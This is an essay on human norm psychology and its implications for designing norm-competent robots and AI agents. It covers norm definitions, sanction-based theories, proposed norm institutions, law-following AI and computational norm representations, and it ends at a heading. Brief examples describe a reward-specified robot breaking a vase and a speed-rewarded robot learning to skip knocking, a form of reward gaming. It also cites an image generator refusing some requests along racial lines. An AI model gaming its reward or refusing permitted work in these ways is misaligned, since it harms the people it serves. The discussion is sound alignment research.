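# What human norm psychology implies for building norm-competent AI systems

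## How people learn and follow norms, and what norm competence means

Norm psychology is the set of human capacities for noticing, learning, following and enforcing a group's rules, most of which are unwritten. A new care assistant in a residential home gets a contract, a rota and a fire drill. None of these covers the rules that staff knock and wait before entering a bedroom, that the armchair by the window belongs in practice to one resident, or that nobody discusses a resident's health in the corridor. The assistant will probably learn all this within a fortnight from watching, asking and getting one or two disapproving looks. The same rules apply to a robot that carries trays in the home, and its builders need to know what the assistant's ability consists of before they can decide how much of it the robot needs.

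### What makes a rule a norm

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm, with robots in mind, as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction (prevalence) and demand that others follow it (normative demand). Both conditions can be stronger or weaker.

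Norms differ from preferences and shared habits in that people demand that others follow them. Many people put milk in their coffee but do not require others to, so taking milk is a widespread preference. They do expect each other to queue for the coffee, so queuing is a norm. The whole staff of a care home may take their tea at eleven, but this is only a shared habit if nobody comments when a colleague skips it. Values are broader than norms. The value of dignity bears on many actions in many settings, whereas the norm "knock and wait" tells a person what to do at a bedroom door.

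Malle and colleagues describe the individual separately from the group. In their account, an agent has a representation of a norm if it knows that conditions (i) and (ii) hold, and it complies with the norm if it also tries to follow the instruction because they hold. A robot programmed to pause at every door matches the home's norm without complying with it in this sense, and it will go on pausing even if the staff stop knocking.

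### Whether a norm needs sanctions

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, ask how a group of self-interested agents with no innate fondness for rules could end up with stable ones. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the answer they published in 2012. A source that the whole group recognises, such as a court or shared custom, sorts acts into punishable and not punishable. Hadfield and Weingast call this source a classification institution. When members predictably punish the punishable acts, everyone learns to avoid them, and a regular pattern of behaviour results. The theory therefore explains how norms arise instead of assuming they already exist. The hard part is getting ordinary members to punish, and to punish the same acts, but once a group manages this, compliance follows.

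Punishment here means any sanction, that is, any cost that others impose for a disapproved act, from a frown or exclusion to a fine. The theory depends on third-party punishment, which is sanctioning by someone whom the violation did not harm. An example is a passing colleague who tells an assistant off for barging in on a resident. The colleague is responding to what the home disapproves of, not to a personal grievance, whereas a resident who snaps at the assistant is retaliating.

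The essay lists several reasons a self-interested colleague might punish a violation. People may have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers. The group may sanction members who let violations pass. Or punishing may signal continuing support for the rules and so help keep them from collapsing. Only the innate taste depends on human nature, so the theory needs to assume only that agents rationally pursue their own goals, which is much of its appeal to anyone thinking about machines.

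Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm. They agree that violations often bring criticism or isolation, but they find it entirely conceivable that some community has never needed a sanction to uphold some norm, and they would still call it a norm. This account is closer to Hadfield and Weingast's than it seems. An effective threat may never have to be carried out, so Hadfield and Weingast's theory also covers a home where nobody has told anyone off for years, as long as somebody would speak up if the occasion arose. On their broad reading of "sanction", a colleague voicing a demand already seems to count as a mild one. The accounts disagree only about cases where people expect something of one another but would do nothing, not even frown, if they didn't get it.

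For a builder, the difference matters mostly because it suggests where to look for evidence of norms. A robot designed to learn from punishment watches for people being told off, which may rarely happen in a well-run home.

### Two experiments on holding others to a rule

People start correcting each other very young. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds with invented games. In one game, called "daxing", the player pushes a block across a board with a bat until it drops into a gutter. The adult who taught the game also tipped the board so that the block slid in by itself, and treated this as an accident. A puppet then said it was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult had presented pushing and tipping as equally good things to do and named neither, and the puppet said only that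 it was going to show the child something. The puppet did the same thing in both conditions, but it was a mistake only in the daxing condition.

Both age groups objected more when Max's action was a mistake. The three-year-olds often objected in the language of rules ("It does not go like this!"), while the two-year-olds mostly gave orders. Orders are weaker evidence that a child is applying a rule, because they may express only a preference. The control children in this version had never learned a rule, so Rakoczy and colleagues ran a further study in which every child learned and played the game. Max built with the blocks in both conditions, which differed only in whether he had said he would dax too or would rather build. The three-year-olds protested much more when he had said he would dax, and a separate group of two-year-olds, with simpler games, showed the same pattern less explicitly.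 A three-year-old can therefore learn a rule in a single session, tie it to a context and hold a newcomer to it, with nothing personal at stake.

This may not have been a *social norm*. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules of a game define the game, and that such rules are not social norms. Someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, but a care assistant who never knocks is rude and still a care assistant. On this view, real norms are negotiable and change with the situation, and children begin to grasp them in their first year, as a practical skill they learn by taking part. Rakoczy and colleagues themselves acknowledge that games may be a special case, because they are separate from the rest of social life.

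The objection has some force. Daxing came with a name and an adult to explain it, and a care home's customs mostly come with neither. But there is other evidence that children do without such help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) surveys studies in which children acquired norms without explicit teaching, sometimes after seeing an action once. If anything they overdo it, and take what is merely usual for what is required. (Over-imitation, the copying of steps that a task does not need, may draw on related machinery.)

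Adults will pay to enforce a rule on behalf of a stranger. In *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms*, the economists Fehr and Fischbacher gave one player 100 points and let that player transfer any amount up to half to a second player, who had none. A third player, the observer, held 50 points and could spend them to punish the first player, who lost three points for every point spent. The players were anonymous, met only once and exchanged their points for real money afterwards, so an observer who cared only about money would have spent nothing. About 60 per cent of observers chose to punish at each level of giving below an equal split, and the punishment rose as the gift shrank. When the first player gave nothing, observers spent 14 points on average, which took 42 from that player.

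The study had only 22 observers, and they stated in advance how they would respond to each possible gift, which may have made them less angry. The more serious doubt is whether the result holds outside the laboratory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, people who record their reactions to everyday violations seldom report confronting anyone. Instead, they gossip about the offender or keep away. Those who do confront the offender tend to be the victim or someone who cares about the victim. Ethnographers have found that third-party punishment is rare in several small-scale societies. When observers have the choice, they often prefer rewarding good conduct to punishing bad conduct.

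These findings are evidence against a general urge to confront wrongdoers even when doing so leaves one worse off. They are much weaker evidence against Hadfield and Weingast's account, which counts avoiding someone as a sanction, and gossip can lead to sanctions. The findings do mean that much of the disapproval in a care home will be indirect, and that people will express some of it only after the offender has left the room.

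### One mechanism to learn, another to act

Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich's influential model, presented in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012), draws such findings together by proposing two innate mechanisms. The acquisition mechanism picks up cues that a norm is in force nearby, works out what the norm requires and passes the result to the implementation mechanism. Acquisition starts early in childhood and runs automatically, and people cannot switch it off. The implementation mechanism stores these norms, detects violations, and motivates people to comply and to punish those who do not. Sripada and Stich point out that adults teach children the rules but hardly ever teach them to be angry at rule-breakers. A child who has learned that hitting babies is wrong needs no further instruction to get angry at people who hit babies.

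They also doubt that punishment triggers the learning. Children acquire some rules before they have seen anyone punished for breaking them, and others without ever seeing a violation. If that is right, a machine that learned only from sanctions would miss evidence that children use.

In this model, people follow a norm as an end in itself and not merely as a means to something else. Sociologists and anthropologists use the term internalization for coming to follow a norm this way, without needing an outside reward or threat. In the model, a norm becomes motivating simply by entering the store, though other motives can outweigh it. A diner may feel that a tip is due and still keep the money. This account is in some tension with that of Malle and colleagues, for whom a compliant person follows a rule *because* others follow it and demand it. The two ideas are compatible if people learn from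 others' conduct which rules are in force, and internalization motivates them to comply.

Sripada and Stich call their model a first pass, and researchers still dispute whether people are born with a dedicated system for norms or develop the ability through general learning, for instance by tracking what members of their group usually do. A dedicated system in people would give builders a reason to include a separate component for norms in a machine, but if general learning is enough, a capable learner with the right social experience might not need one.

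### Knowing the norms, learning them and being moved by them

The care assistant knows the home's norms, feels bound by them, and could learn those of another home. A builder could supply these three abilities separately. A robot with a complete list of the home's customs has only the knowledge, so it will do well until a new manager changes the customs or the home moves it to a floor with different ones.

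The proposal in *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) focuses on the ability to learn norms. Hadfield argues that a person placed in any human community, at any point in history, could work out what is acceptable there without arriving with a list. This ability is called normative competence, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. Hadfield leaves open whether an AI system needs specialised processing to do this or could rely on its general abilities.

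Competence of this kind does not guarantee good conduct. A thief on the staff may understand the home's norms better than anyone and use that skill to steal when nobody is looking. The essay therefore distinguishes normative competence from normative compliance, the principled adherence to a community's rules as they change. It explains the difference with Adam Smith's view that a moral person consults an imagined impartial spectator and tries to avoid deserving blame, even for an act that would "be blamed by nobody".

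Hadfield and Weingast's theory assumes only that agents avoid predictable punishment, which gives them no reason to follow a norm when punishment is unlikely. Smith's spectator would give them a reason, but it is an addition to the theory, and it looks much like what Sripada and Stich mean by intrinsic motivation. So a builder who wants a robot to knock even when the resident is asleep and the corridor is empty cannot rely on sensitivity to sanctions alone.

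In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar uses "normative competence" differently, to mean the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He separates the analytical part, knowing which reasons support which action, from the practical part, being disposed to act on them. His laboratory, the MINT Research Lab, concentrates on moral reasons. According to its *Alignment is normative competence in action*, the lab looks at whether a model identifies what matters in a case, connects those features to reasons, turns the reasons into a verdict, and reaches judgments that fit together. The lab does not primarily test whether the verdict is right, because reasonable people disagree about verdicts.

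Suppose the staff of a care home lock the garden door at six because they always have. A newcomer who is competent in Hadfield's sense predicts that leaving it open will annoy them, while one who is competent in Lazar's sense asks whether there is any good reason to keep the residents in. The two senses overlap, because Lazar also says a competent system must handle social norms, and thinks these may matter more than morality when AI agents have to cooperate with one another. But success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. Lazar reports that language models now outperform people, including philosophers, at identifying the morally relevant features of short written cases. He adds that whoever summarizes a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters, and the newcomer in the care home has to do that work unaided.

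## Deciding whose norms count and who settles doubtful cases

The most direct way to build a norm-following robot for the care home would be to write down the home's norms and program them in. Somebody would first have to decide whose version to use, since the manager, the night staff and the residents may disagree about the armchair by the window. Even if they agreed, the list wouldn't cover every case.

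### Why a list of rules runs out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. When a vase of water appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because nothing in the reward concerns vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, although nobody mentioned vases to them either. They know they might have to pay for the breakage, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and they would probably feel ashamed. In legal language, their contract has an implied term about vases, which comes from the norms and laws of the surrounding community.

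Human contracts need such help because they are always incomplete. A complete contract would state what each party owes the other for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can foresee every situation, and writing down even the foreseeable ones would cost too much. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect a court to fill it later with better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals designers set for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, so a badly specified goal is normal and not a sign of careless engineering.

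Specifying more does not reliably help. Economists have found that when a job has several tasks, rewarding the easily measured ones can draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Similarly, a tray robot rewarded for speed may learn to skip knocking.

A rule protecting vases would also sometimes be wrong. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that embedding a community's norms in a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want builders to give the machine the worker's ability to predict what the community would punish. Their argument allows a short list of firm rules,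 as long as nobody relies on it for everything else.

The outside norms have gaps too, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out. Rules have to be general, so they leave some cases unclear. Staff may all accept that residents deserve privacy but disagree about whether the robot should enter when a resident hasn't answered the knock and may have fallen. Somebody has to settle such questions, and the others have to accept the answer.

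### How an institution gets people to punish the same acts

In the theory outlined above, a classification institution does this job. Hadfield and Weingast (2012) show how in *What is Law?*, using a model in which one seller trades repeatedly with two buyers, A and B. Nobody can compel anyone else. Each buyer cares only about their own purchases, and the only sanction is to stop buying for a round.

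In an invented example, the good costs the seller 6 to supply properly, sells for 10 and is worth 20 to each of two buyers. The seller occasionally gets a chance to cheat on one delivery, which saves the 6 and leaves the buyer with something worthless. If only the cheated buyer boycotts the seller in the next round, the seller loses a profit of 4, so cheating still pays. If both buyers boycott, the seller loses 8, and cheating doesn't pay. In general, a joint boycott deters the seller when c < 2δ(P − c), where P is the price, c is the cost of proper supply and δ is what a unit of next round's money is worth to the seller now.

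So A needs B's help, but B does not know what A would count as cheating, because buyers use goods for different purposes and a late delivery that ruins one may not bother another. B also has no obvious reason to join a boycott, since that means giving up a profitable purchase over somebody else's loss.

The institution removes the first obstacle by ruling publicly on which deliveries are wrongful. Its rulings will not always match B's own view, but B can estimate from past rulings how often they will. Suppose the seller, if undeterred, would cheat B in one round out of five. An ordinary round is then worth 6 to B on average (four chances in five of getting something worth 20, minus the price of 10), which B gives up by boycotting. If the institution condemns half of the deliveries that B would object to, deterring those is worth 2 a round to B. B therefore recovers the loss within a few rounds,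 provided the boycott does deter the seller from then on.

B boycotts over A's loss to show that B still supports the institution. Only B knows whether the institution still serves B's interests. If B failed to boycott, A and the seller would infer that it does not. They would stop expecting joint boycotts, and the seller would go back to cutting corners.

The legal attributes that Hadfield and Weingast describe follow from what the buyers need. The rulings must be general, because buyers have to predict the verdict on cases that the institution has never ruled on, and stable, so that today's rulings are a guide to next year's. They must also be clear. If A and B read them differently, one will boycott alone, and the other's failure to join will look like a loss of support. The institution must be neutral, because if B's private judgement were the standard, A and the seller could not work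 out the verdict for themselves. Legal philosophers associate much the same features with the rule of law, usually on moral grounds, but in the model these features matter because they keep self-interested people willing to punish.

The proof shows that such an order can hold together once it exists. Hadfield and Weingast do not model how one comes about, and they argue only informally for some of the attributes, including neutrality. The model also makes every buyer's participation essential. In a group of several hundred, one buyer's absence would hardly matter, so the wish to signal support would be a much weaker motive for taking part.

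### A supplier whom an official dislikes

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay applies the theory to an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. The retailer has told it to go by price, quality and reliability, and there may be thousands of suppliers, so constant human supervision would be expensive. A local elected official then sends a message urging the retailer not to buy from a certain supplier. Depending on the version of the case, the official complains that the supplier opposed the official's re-election, engaged in unfair labour practices, or insulted a wealthy local resident.

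The retailer's instructions do not cover this. The agent must first predict how the relevant institutions, formal and informal, would classify dropping the supplier. Many communities would condemn a retailer that helped an official punish an opponent. Unfair labour practices are a more acceptable reason to drop it, but the agent would need to know whether a court has found that they occurred and whether the labour rules are controversial. The insult might breach a norm of civility, or dropping the supplier over it might be special treatment for the rich.

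The agent then has to predict who would respond, and how. Customers might complain, a regulator might take an interest, and other firms might avoid a retailer known for giving in to political pressure. The agent needs these predictions to weigh the risk of sanctions against the supplier's commercial value. According to the essay, even an agent with substantial normative competence and a grounding in core democratic norms would struggle here, because the norms are ambiguous and it has no clear outside reference to consult.

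### Institutions that an AI agent can consult

The essay proposes that Model Specification Institutions supply that reference. Their members might form citizens' assemblies, expert panels, digital juries or oversight boards. Democratic procedures would determine how to select members, much as law governs the selection of judges and jurors. AI developers, who now choose the participants when they collect "democratic" inputs for training, would not choose these members.

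The members would write and maintain a document setting out the norms. The institution would then produce reward models, which score a system's behaviour during training, and examples of compliant behaviour. It would also provide or support an online service that classifies proposed actions on request. An agent could learn the norms in training, reason from the document when a case comes up, or query the service while acting.

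In the official's case, a retailers' trade association could set up an institution whose document commits members' agents to resisting political pressure. Retailers would be free to stay out. An agent might be able to tell from the document alone that it should not drop a supplier for opposing the official. For the labour complaint or the insult, the agent might have to query the service, which would refer the question to a human jury or return a prediction of the jury's verdict. Real jury decisions would regularly correct the predictions. If a political community did not want to leave the matter to individual retailers, it could pass a law binding their agents, and the state could run a service that confirms, for instance, whether a court order is valid.

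The essay proposes this design but reports no trial of it. Human juries would be too slow for most of the questions that a large population of agents would send, so predictions would settle nearly all of them, and whoever trained the predictor would hold much of the jury's power. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, an institution that publishes rulings has authority only if people punish according to them, so an agent that meets several would-be authorities has to find out which one the group follows.

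### An early test of finding the authority

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in a simulated farming village called Normative Orchards. At the start of each round, one or more Chieftains announced which fruit everyone should harvest. The established villagers followed fixed scripts for harvesting and criticised anyone who departed from their practice. A newcomer was told only to be a good citizen. The newcomer ran on GPT-4, a language model far weaker than those of 2026.

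Some newcomers also had a normative module, a separate part of the agent that inferred the local norms and adjusted the agent's choices to them. For each action the agent considered, the module estimated whether the community would criticise it and whether each Chieftain would. It weighted each Chieftain according to how well that Chieftain's verdicts matched the community's.

In the first experiment, a single Chieftain called for apples and the villagers ignored the call. With only one villager present, the newcomer with the module still harvested apples, more often when there were more kinds of fruit to choose from. With five villagers, it almost stopped harvesting them. The newcomer without the module kept picking a large share of apples despite the criticism. In the second experiment, there were several Chieftains, and all the villagers obeyed the same one. The newcomer with the module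 picked that Chieftain's fruit at least 90 per cent of the time in every condition. The newcomer without it often failed to settle on the right fruit, especially when there were few villagers.

The module therefore worked, but in very easy conditions. Sarkar and colleagues ran each condition three times, and the newcomer's behaviour settled within four to eight rounds. The villagers never disagreed with one another, and some of their criticisms named the Chieftain concerned. A newcomer that ignored the Chieftains and copied its neighbours would have scored perfectly in both experiments. A harder test would have the authoritative Chieftain switch fruit, to see whether the newcomer switches before its neighbours do. GPT-4's poor performance without the module is little evidence that current models need one.

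### Following the law, or the developer's principles

Builders could also rely on an existing authority, the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them, above all in government and other high-stakes settings. The agents would read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so nobody would have to translate statutes into code.

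O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values chosen by AI developers mainly because they consider it more legitimate. They cite Google's image generator Gemini, which in early 2024 portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Critics took this as evidence that the company was building its employees' politics into its product. Laws, by contrast, come from elected legislatures, and independent courts review them. People also largely agree on which texts count as law, legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical ones, and courts can settle disputes about them. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that law should be the only constraint.

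The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises this approach, along with others, for treating norms as fixed content to load into a machine. The criticism is only partly fair, because O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule in doubtful cases, which amounts to consulting a classification institution. They admit that this has limits. Many rules that bind governments will probably never come before a court, and the agent must not base its prediction on the chance of bribing a judge or hiding evidence. But the public already mostly accepts court rulings, and a Model Specification Institution would have to earn that acceptance.

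Coverage is a bigger problem. The law doesn't address everyday norms such as who gets the armchair by the window. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that existing law may miss actions that are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI systems, and that legal concepts such as intent do not transfer easily to machines. The law can also cover too much. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, summarise discussions among more than forty scholars in Cambridge. One worry was that automatic compliance would give force to rarely enforced rules that legislators never meant to be applied so strictly. People often resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support.

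Developer-written principles can cover conduct that the law does not regulate. In Constitutional AI, for example, a developer uses a written set of principles to train a model. The developer can revise the principles without waiting for a legislature, and few people object when they concern traits such as honesty. But these principles are another list with gaps, written by a small group that the affected communities did not choose. Care home staff do not reprimand each other for breaching a technology company's principles, so the robot cannot learn from those principles what the staff will accept. The principles work better as a minimum standard that rules out a few things in every home.

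### Plural societies, capture and unjust norms

Hadfield and Weingast's account requires the whole group to share one classification of conduct, but a plural society has many. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, different groups can each have their own classification for some domain of life, and further institutions decide where one group's authority ends. For example, under the US Constitution, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not physically abuse children.

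This works while people accept the boundaries. Suppose a supplier's salesperson sends emails disparaging a racial group. One community may want the retailer's agent to buy elsewhere, while another may consider a salesperson's opinions irrelevant to trade. If the retailer belongs to the first and the supplier to the second, and they recognise no common umpire, the theory gives the agent no way to choose. The agent can at least tell the retailer what it is likely to lose with each choice.

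People would also have a strong incentive to capture an institution that steers millions of agents. Democratic selection of its members would help. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a similar danger, that one district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent with a single ruling. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. Hadfield and Weingast's model contains a more basic safeguard. The institution has no force of its own, so when its rulings stop serving people, they stop punishing and its authority ends. This only works if people can withdraw their support. Agents built to obey an institution's online service would keep obeying it after the institution was captured, and if they also did much of the punishing, human disapproval would have less effect.

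A stable order also does not have to be just. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the institution needs to serve only those whose help is necessary for effective punishment. In their example, two buyers belong to the elite and a third is a peasant. If the elite buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the rulings can ignore every wrong done to the peasant. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay avoids this problem by aiming only for democratic orders, which respect the equal worth of their members and let them change the rules. It mentions the requirement that businesses serve customers of all races as one such change. But an agent that had learned a segregated town's norms before that change would have helped to turn customers away, and a law-following agent would not have refused to help where the law permitted it.

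O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect and that legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to develop. The ability to predict every ruling and sanction would not give an agent grounds for calling a norm unjust. It would have to get those grounds elsewhere, such as from a constitution, a developer's principles or its own moral reasoning, and that requires normative competence in Lazar's sense as well as Hadfield's.

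## Representing a norm inside a machine

Whichever authority the tray robot follows, it has to store the norms and find the right one when it needs it. People will also expect more of it than that. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) say that any robot that helps or looks after people needs four things: a system of norms with the language and concepts to talk about them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication.

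In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle describe the abilities a robot needs to follow norms and respond to violations. A norm system gives the robot concepts such as "forbidden" and "obligatory", along with information about what counts as a violation and which sanctions usually follow. Moral cognition lets it detect when someone, itself included, has broken a norm and judge how much blame is due. Affect is useful mainly for prediction. A robot with a model of resentment can predict how a resident will react if it barges in, without feeling resentment itself. Decision making means planning within the norms and distinguishing intended harm from harm that is a side effect of something legitimate. Communication includes justifying a violation afterwards.

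A year later, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Malle and Scheutz list moral vocabulary as a separate, fifth element. They predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have norms, the vocabulary and at least one of the other three. This prediction is about how the robot appears to people, and a robot could talk fluently about norms and still not act on them. The norm system matters most to a builder because a robot cannot avoid, notice or explain violations of a norm it does not represent in any form.

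### Six properties of human norms

In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues describe six properties of human norms and what each would require of a machine.

Each type of norm affects a robot's goals differently. A prescription, such as "answer the call bell", gives the robot a goal, and a stronger prescription gives that goal a higher priority. A permission leaves the robot's existing goals unchanged. A prohibition makes the robot drop a goal if pursuing it would involve a forbidden action or result. A robot that compared every step of every possible plan with everything forbidden would never finish planning, so Malle and colleagues suggest that it should plan mainly from the few prescriptions for its present context. An early design by Scheutz and Malle instead gives each task its own short list of impermissible actions. If a step is on the list, the robot looks for an alternative, and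 it considers overriding the prohibition only if it finds none.

Norms also depend on context. Malle and colleagues asked people what one is supposed to do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path. Of the norms people mentioned, 95 per cent applied to only one scene, so a robot has to identify the scene before it can select a norm.

The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how specific norms are to one scene. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) took the ten most-mentioned norms for each of eight scenes and found that 87.5 per cent of the prescriptions, but only 48.8 per cent of the prohibitions, were unique to one scene. They then asked other people directly whether norms from one scene held in another. These participants accepted about half of the imported prescriptions and two-thirds of the imported prohibitions.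 Evidently, people apply many norms to a scene that they don't mention when listing its norms. The scenes, which included a cave, were also very different from one another, and the lounge and dining room of a care home would share far more norms. A robot that treated such lists as complete would drop rules that still applied each time it changed rooms.

The third property is prevalence. In the 2019 data, the share of participants who mentioned a norm fell from 94 per cent for a scene's most-mentioned norm to 21 per cent for its eighth. These figures show how many participants thought of a norm, not how many people follow it. When the 2021 study named a scene's own prescriptions in the question, 95 per cent of answers accepted them, so a low figure may only mean that a norm didn't come to mind. Watching people rarely gives a robot a good estimate of compliance either. Malle and colleagues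 therefore want the designer to supply a starting value, which the robot corrects by observing people and asking them.

Normative demand comes in degrees, and ordinary English has words for them. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people ranked and rated such words. The resulting scale has five grades of prescription (suggested, encouraged, called for, expected, required) and five of prohibition (frowned upon, objectionable, unacceptable, barred, forbidden). On a scale from 1 to 11, "suggested" averaged 5.4 and "required" 10.3, while "frowned upon" averaged 4.3 and "forbidden" 10.6. A robot could therefore get a first estimate of a norm's strength from the word a staff member uses. However, participants rated the words without any particular act in mind, and "unacceptable" may be milder when applied to gossip than to theft. The robot also has to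 store demand separately from prevalence, because staff may keep insisting that everyone sign the visitors' book long after most people have stopped.

These degrees matter most when every available action would violate a norm, because the robot can then try to keep the total severity of its violations low.

Finally, Malle and colleagues suspect that the norms for a context form a network, with strong or widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge. In a machine, each node would be an instruction, and each link would represent how likely two norms are to become active together. People tend to mention more widely shared norms earlier, which fits this idea, but a simple ranked list would produce the same pattern, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of a network. Builders can leave out the network structure until there is direct evidence for it.

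### Why "if library, then quiet" fails as a formula

An obvious way to write a norm in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is C → O(A), or "if the context is C, then action A is obligatory". The problem is that in standard logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. So while a robot is in the kitchen, "if the robot is in the library, it must sing" is true, and so is every other rule about what it must do in the library.

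The formula also doesn't allow exceptions. If being in the library is enough to make silence obligatory, it is still enough during a fire. The builder would have to write every exception into C in advance, and would face the same problem as the author of a complete contract.

Malle and colleagues refer to a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. These statements don't sound contradictory, but their most natural translation into standard deontic logic implies both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to. Other translations avoid the contradiction, but they make one of the statements follow from another, although the statements are independent in English.

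Two rules of this form can also clash without anyone having done wrong. Scheutz and Malle imagine a robot looking after a largely immobile person who wakes in severe pain and asks for medication. One rule requires the robot to give the medication if the person is in pain. Another requires the robot to withhold it if the robot lacks its supervisor's permission, and the supervisor can't be reached because the wireless connection is down. Both conditions hold, so the robot is obligated both to give the medication and to withhold it. The formulas don't specify which obligation is stronger.

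Malle and colleagues propose instead to assign a value, written D(A, C), to each pair of an action and a context. The value runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). An action's value in the library doesn't determine its value in the kitchen, and "library during a fire" can have a separate value. A confidence interval around the value represents prevalence as uncertainty.

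### From the library to the staff party

Suppose the tray robot has to carry a cake through the care home's library to a staff party in the lounge. Its table might contain these entries. All the numbers are invented, and the intervals are in brackets.

| Action | Library | Staff party |
|---|---|---|
| Speak at normal volume | 0.15 (0.05–0.25) | 0.50 (0.40–0.60) |
| Offer cake to whoever is there | 0.25 (0.10–0.40) | 0.90 (0.80–1.00) |
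| Mention a resident's health | 0.05 (0.00–0.10) | 0.15 (0.00–0.40) |

In the library, the first two values are well below 0.5, so the robot passes the readers in silence and doesn't offer them cake. When it reaches the party, offering cake becomes a goal, while talking is optional. Then somebody asks how a certain resident is. The interval is wide here because the robot has heard some of the staff discuss residents at parties, but even its upper end is below 0.5, so the robot declines to answer. If the upper end had been 0.6, the robot would have had good reason to ask the manager first.

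In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) show how an algorithm could fill in part of such a table. They gave it 30 people's judgements on whether various actions are permitted in a library and on a jogging path. Four of the actions, including running, were judged for both places. The algorithm adjusted an interval for each action after each person's answers, and the intervals gradually narrowed towards the share of people who had said yes. It learned that running is fine on the path but not in the library. It did not have to recognise either place, because the data came sorted by scene. Its intervals measured the evidence for a yes-or-no claim, such as "running is permitted here", and not how strongly anyone insists on it.

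A single value with an interval cannot represent everything a robot needs to know about a norm. If half the staff require something and the other half forbid it, the result is about 0.5 with a wide interval, the same as if the robot knew nothing. Asking more people would not remove the disagreement. The interval also cannot show that hardly anyone signs the visitors' book although everyone demands it, because the staff are certain about the demand. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) solves this second problem by storing the community, the context, the action, the strength of demand and the prevalence separately. Its scale runs from −1 to +1 and also includes the robot's practical aims. "Be efficient" might be a mild prescription of 0.3, for example, so the robot can weigh speed against politeness in the same units.

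### What older agents stored

Computer scientists have long written explicit norms into software agents. Many used the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, in which an agent chooses its actions by reasoning from what it believes, what it wants and what it has already decided to do. One such design, BOID, added obligations. *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance* reports that BOID handled no other type of norm and that programmers had to fix the obligations in advance. Another system, EMIL, could learn norms by observing other agents, but it then obeyed every norm it recognised, whatever its own goals.

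Criado and colleagues modelled their agent on Sripada and Stich's two mechanisms, one to acquire norms and one to implement them. Each norm has six parts: its type, the condition that activates it, the condition that ends it, what the agent must do or avoid, the sanction for violation, and the reward for compliance. When its beliefs satisfy the activation condition, the agent creates a temporary copy of the norm for that case. It then works out which active norms fit together best with its other beliefs and desires, and complies with those.

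Unlike D(A, C), this record contains an expiry condition and a sanction. An agent meant to respond to sanctions would need the latter. But the definition doesn't include how strongly people demand the norm. Criado and colleagues attach a number from 0 to 1 to each norm, but it can stand for the reputation of whoever reported the norm, how widely agents accept it, or its expected usefulness, so a builder would have to choose.

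Both kinds of record are explicit, and Malle and colleagues consider this essential. A system that learns only which action earns the most approval has no record of whether that action reflects a norm, a habit or convenience, so it cannot report which norm it is following or detect that two norms conflict. Explicit records are also easier to correct. A member of staff can use a single sentence to fix any of the three mistakes that Malle, Rosen and colleagues distinguish: the robot may misjudge the context, lack a norm for it, or give a norm the wrong strength.

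The older agent designs mostly assumed that the agent would know when a norm's activation condition was met. "If at a party" is easy to write, but the agent still has to work out whether it is at one.

### Recognising the context

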